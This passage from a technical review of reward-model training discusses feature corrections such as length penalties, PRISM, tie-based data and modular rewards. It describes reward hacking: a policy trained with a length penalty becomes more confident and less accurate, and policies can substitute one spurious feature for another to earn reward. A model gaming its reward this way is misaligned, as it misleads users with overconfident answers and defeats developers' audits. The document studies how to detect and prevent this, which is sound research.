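$$s(\theta + a + b) \approx s(\theta) + \nabla s\cdot a + \nabla s\cdot b + a^\top H\, b$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of s. Independent control requires both ∇s·a and aᵀHb to be close to zero. The first is the side effect of the helpfulness vector alone, and the second is the extra effect of applying both vectors together.

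The cosine similarity between two preference vectors, an obvious check on their independence, does not measure how adding one vector affects the other's objective. Suppose helpfulness training changes only one parameter and harmlessness training changes only another. Their cosine is zero, but if the first parameter also makes the model comply with dangerous requests, adding the helpfulness vector still makes it less safe. A cosine that looks negligible can also be far above chance. Two random directions among 8 billion parameters would have a cosine of about 0.00001, so a value of 0.05 would be thousands of times larger. The direct test is to vary only η₁, the coefficient on the helpfulness vector, and measure harmlessness, honesty and everything else the developer cares about.

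### Removing one feature from a reward

ArmoRM's verbosity correction is one of many methods that find a feature the reward model shouldn't reward and subtract its effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what can happen when a policy trains on the corrected reward. It distinguishes the *audit distribution*, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which a developer checks the reward model, from the *policy-induced distribution*, the responses the policy writes after training on the reward.

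Their measure of how much a reward r depends on a list of features Φ is called *linear reliance*:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

These are the coefficients from regressing the reward on all the features at once, without a constant, using the audit distribution. The standard correction removes feature i by projection:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

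On the audit distribution, the correction reduces the reliance on feature i to exactly zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. The correction will pass any audit of feature i because the developer calculated it from the same data.

To see how correcting the reward affects the policy, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They classify the result by the change in the *true* reward, meaning what the developer actually wants, and by any change in the other spurious features.

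| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a substitution, the policy stops exploiting the removed feature and exploits a related one more. Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, which a smaller correction would fix. It can also happen because the feature contained useful information, in which case a smaller correction usually does less damage but doesn't bring an improvement.

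### Why different outcomes can look the same in an audit

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no audit-distribution score can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses an example simple enough to work through with numbers.

Suppose a developer cares only about accuracy, but the reward model gives a response 0.5 points per unit of length, some points for confidence, and 1 point per unit of accuracy. The policy trains with the usual penalty, of strength 1, for moving away from its starting point. If the three features follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's responses, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, which is an exact version of Lu and Jiang's covariance law. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −0.5 times the covariance between length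 and confidence, and average accuracy by −0.5 times the covariance between length and accuracy.

Here are four starting policies. Each feature has a variance of 1, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | Success |
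| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same audit set, original reward and corrected reward, and average length falls by 0.5 in each. Ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any other score computed on the audit set are therefore identical in all four cases. Knowing the true reward of every response in the audit set wouldn't distinguish the cases, because those values are identical too. The outcomes differ only because the starting policies differ, and the audit set contains no information about those policies.

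The proof depends on that last condition. If the developer drew the audit set from the starting policy, they could measure the correlations in the table before training. In principle, they could even predict the trained policy by weighting each response by exp(reward / penalty strength). But as training gets heavier, a few responses with very high rewards get nearly all the weight. With normally distributed rewards whose standard deviation is three times the penalty strength, 10,000 responses contain about as much information as one response from the trained policy. A fresh audit set from the current policy is therefore useful for predicting the effects of light training but not heavy training. Public reward-model benchmarks are less useful still, because their responses usually come from other models.

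The second theorem shows that testing both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by average changes between the two policies. A developer can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but needs a good measure of the true reward, which is usually missing, and a list of the spurious features that might change. If the list omits confidence, for example, a harmful substitution will look like an overcorrection.

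A correction can also change how strongly the reward trains the policy. In one of the paper's examples, the reward has three parts, two of which are negatively correlated with the part that the correction removes. The removed part had been canceling some of the variation in the others, so removing it raises the reward's standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41. With the penalty unchanged, the policy then moves further from its starting point. Benchmarks that check only which response scores higher can't detect a change in scale, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale before and after a correction.

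### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

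| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

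It is less certain that the policy replaced length with confidence as a way to earn reward. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A model trained to be brief may leave out both its hedges and the reasoning it needs to answer correctly. Its answers would then become more confident and less accurate even if confidence had no effect on the reward. Scoring the same short answers with and without hedges would show whether the Skywork model rewards confidence strongly enough to explain the change.

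The experiment also used fixed penalties instead of estimating how much the Skywork model relied on length. If a penalty of 8 points was larger than the model's original preference for length, it created a preference for shorter responses. The result is good evidence that correcting for length can damage honesty, but it doesn't show what an accurately sized correction would do.

The researchers also tested published length corrections without training a new policy. They applied the corrections to five reward models and examined which of several responses each model chose as best. One method cut the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the corrected versions of the four strongest reward models favored shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. This resembles the example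 of essays and factual questions above. On grade-school math problems, all five models favored longer responses after the correction, and for one of them the accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish a clean success:

- In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these failures came from the new tests of published corrections, and one of those two involved a method that three of the paper's own authors had developed.
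- Twelve tested a policy and found an improvement but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features.
- The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward for a policy at all.

This doesn't mean that the 30 methods failed. Most of them may work, but their published results are also compatible with substitution.

Lowering the weight on helpfulness in a modular reward subtracts part of the helpfulness score from the total, so it changes every property that covaries with helpfulness in the policy's responses. An audit of the 19 ArmoRM scores on a fixed dataset can't show how large those changes will be.

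### Correcting several features at once

One answer to substitution is to correct the related features too. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a training method called PRISM, which has no connection to the PRISM Alignment Dataset. It changes the Bradley-Terry loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\phi_j)^2$$

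K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features, such as length and tone, and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting K trains the reward model to produce a larger difference in score on well-matched pairs, where shortcuts are of little use. The effect is small because λ₁ is at most 0.1, which changes a pair's influence on the model by at most about 10%. The last term penalizes any correlation between the reward and each shortcut feature within a batch of training examples.

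With the same Llama 3 model and preference data, PRISM raised the average RewardBench score from 84.7 to 87.8. The researchers also used the reward model to choose among eight responses from a Gemma model and to label pairs for DPO. The resulting policies won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 than policies based on three other reward models, and their responses were moderate in length. This is better evidence than ArmoRM has because it includes results from policies.

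Their evidence that PRISM removed the shortcuts is weaker. On RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, the rewards had correlations close to zero with length, tone and sycophancy. But RM-Bench also sorts its comparisons by style: in the easy ones the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the hard ones the incorrect response is. PRISM got 90.6% of the easy comparisons right and 46.9% of the hard ones. This 44-point gap is slightly larger than the 42-point gap for a Skywork model that ranked just below it. A model that had stopped responding to style would do about equally well on both, so PRISM probably still prefers longer or more heavily formatted responses to the same prompt, despite the near-zero correlations.

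The choice of features is a further problem. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate helpfulness as well as sycophancy and creativity. If the penalty covers all of these features, as the formula implies, it discourages the reward model from rewarding helpfulness. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues still applies when several features are corrected, because the policy can exploit a feature that isn't on the list. Ye and colleagues measured win rates and length for their policies, but measured sycophancy and tone only on the fixed benchmark.

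### Training on ties

A different approach changes the data and leaves the loss alone. Moya and colleagues (2026) add *ties*, pairs of responses that are equally good, and label them at random or in both directions. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at m = 0, so the model learns to give both responses the same score. If they differ in length, it must stop rewarding length to do that.

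The one-parameter reward model from the section on influence functions shows the size of the effect. The longer response won 70 of its 100 training pairs, so the model gave longer responses a bonus of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If we add 100 ties in which the longer response wins 50 times, it wins 120 of 200 pairs. The bonus falls to ln(120/80), or 0.41, so the ties reduce the shortcut but don't eliminate it.

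Moya and colleagues also explain why more ordinary data doesn't help. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarizes their two mechanisms. Winning responses may contain more of a spurious feature on average, which the model learns from the first training step. The spurious feature may also correlate with the features that matter, so some of their weight leaks onto it. *Style-Debiased DPO* cancels the average difference by labeling every tie against the favored style, but according to its analysis, this doesn't remove the leakage.

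In the main experiment with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed.

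| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The second and third rows use the same amount of data, so the improvement from 77% to 87% must come from the kind of ties. The result is clean, but the model is small and the task is artificial, with a formula that determines which hotels are equally good. Nobody has such a formula for honesty, so raters would have to judge when two responses are equally honest, and a rater impressed by length may call a long, slightly dishonest response a tie with a short, honest one. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses a more practical problem by choosing the ties that should reduce spurious reliance most when a developer can train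 on only a few.

For separate objectives, ties have an advantage over projection and correlation penalties because they train an honesty reward to ignore differences in harm between *equally honest* responses without requiring honesty and harmlessness to be uncorrelated overall.

### When removing a correlation removes information

An example with 100 responses shows why that distinction matters. Honesty and harmlessness are each scored 0 or 1, and their correlation is 0.375 because some falsehoods are also dangerous. The last column subtracts 0.375 times the harmlessness score from the honesty score, which leaves an adjusted honesty score that has zero correlation with harmlessness.

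| Response | Number | Honesty | Harmlessness | Corrected honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and safe | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| True but dangerous | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False but safe | 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.375 |
| False and dangerous | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original honesty scores were correct. The corrected scores are higher for dangerous answers than for safe ones, among both truths and falsehoods, so the honesty objective now rewards harm. When the developer adds the harmlessness score back in with equal weight, the total is honesty plus 0.625 times harmlessness. The correction has only lowered the weight on harmlessness, which is hard to notice. An honesty reward trained on ties would give the dangerous falsehood and the safe one the same score.

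A developer should therefore remove a correlation only after finding the feature behind it and deciding that the feature is spurious. Narrower interventions carry less of this risk. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, protected refusal features during fine-tuning without needing to make refusal uncorrelated with anything.

### Separate or joint training

The best argument for separate parts is that they make problems easier to locate. If a policy becomes less honest after a change in weights, a developer with 19 scores per response can see which objectives changed and start looking there, which a single overall score doesn't allow. Some evidence also suggests that a modular reward model is more separate internally. Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to the reward for each of four qualities. The lists overlapped by 50% to 58% in ArmoRM and by 88% in a Skywork model with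 a single score. But in ArmoRM, a component's contribution to the reward was almost uncorrelated with the effect of replacing its activity (a rank correlation of −0.03, from one response pair for each of three qualities). Such a list is therefore a poor guide to why an objective's score changed.

Joint training works better when the right answer depends on both objectives. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed reward models learned to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous, which neither kind of single-objective model could do. If a helpfulness score always favors answering and a harmlessness score always favors refusing, adding them can separate these requests only if the sizes of the scores depend on the request. ArmoRM's gating network is a compromise because it learns from overall preferences how much weight to give each separate score for a given prompt.

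On the present evidence, it makes sense to keep the labels and scores separate for measurement and to combine them in a way that depends on the prompt. The evidence doesn't support treating the weights as independent controls. COVER, Lu and Jiang's method for raising the weight on a lagging objective, uses suitable data for adjusting the weights because it measures covariances on the current policy's responses, but its gains were modest.

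### A practical sequence

The following steps run roughly from cheap to expensive. The order is an inference from their cost, and the support for individual steps varies.

1. **Label the same pairs on every objective, with different raters for each.** This makes conflict rates measurable and prevents one rater's overall impression from affecting every label. The direct evidence comes from Sunkavalli's essay judges, whose halo fell by about half when they scored each criterion in a separate request. Using separate people for honesty and harmlessness should help for the same reason, but that is an inference. Raters should also be able to mark ties, which the developer can use for training later.

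2. **Cross the prompts with the objectives.** Every type of prompt should have labels for every objective, so that "honesty" doesn't also mean "quiz questions". With four types of prompt, 300 pairs of each and three objectives, this takes 3,600 judgments. The reasoning follows from how confounding works, and no experiment has compared crossed and uncrossed preference data directly. The responses should come from many models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that spurious features are more likely when only a few pairs of models write them, and its DPO experiments found such biases on some tasks.

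3. **Run the cheap audits.** These include conflict rates, surface-feature classifiers tested across objectives, and a search for concepts that are more common in the winning responses for both. There is direct evidence that concept searches find planted correlations in text. Whether an audit predicts what a policy will learn is doubtful, since Soubki and colleagues got opposite results from training runs on equally correlated data. A clean audit is not a reason to skip the later steps.

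4. **Cross-evaluate reward models.** Train one per objective, along with one on all of them, and test each on every objective using pairs matched for length and format. Experiments on HH-RLHF show directly that this reveals strong effects. The shuffled-label and reversed-label controls are standard experimental logic, but the main studies didn't use them. If a shared feature turns out to be responsible, the developer can then decide for each objective whether it is spurious, and add ties for the objectives where it is.

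5. **Test the trained policy on every objective.** Start by having the combined reward choose the best of several responses, then do a short reinforcement learning run. Change one weight or correction at a time, repeat the run with several seeds, and compare the policies before and after. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting policies from different model families, and they recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy even when none of them is an objective. This step has the strongest support, from their proof and from the length-penalty experiment. They also cite a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. The step can't detect changes in a property that nobody measures, so some of the testing should consist of people reading the policy's responses without a checklist.
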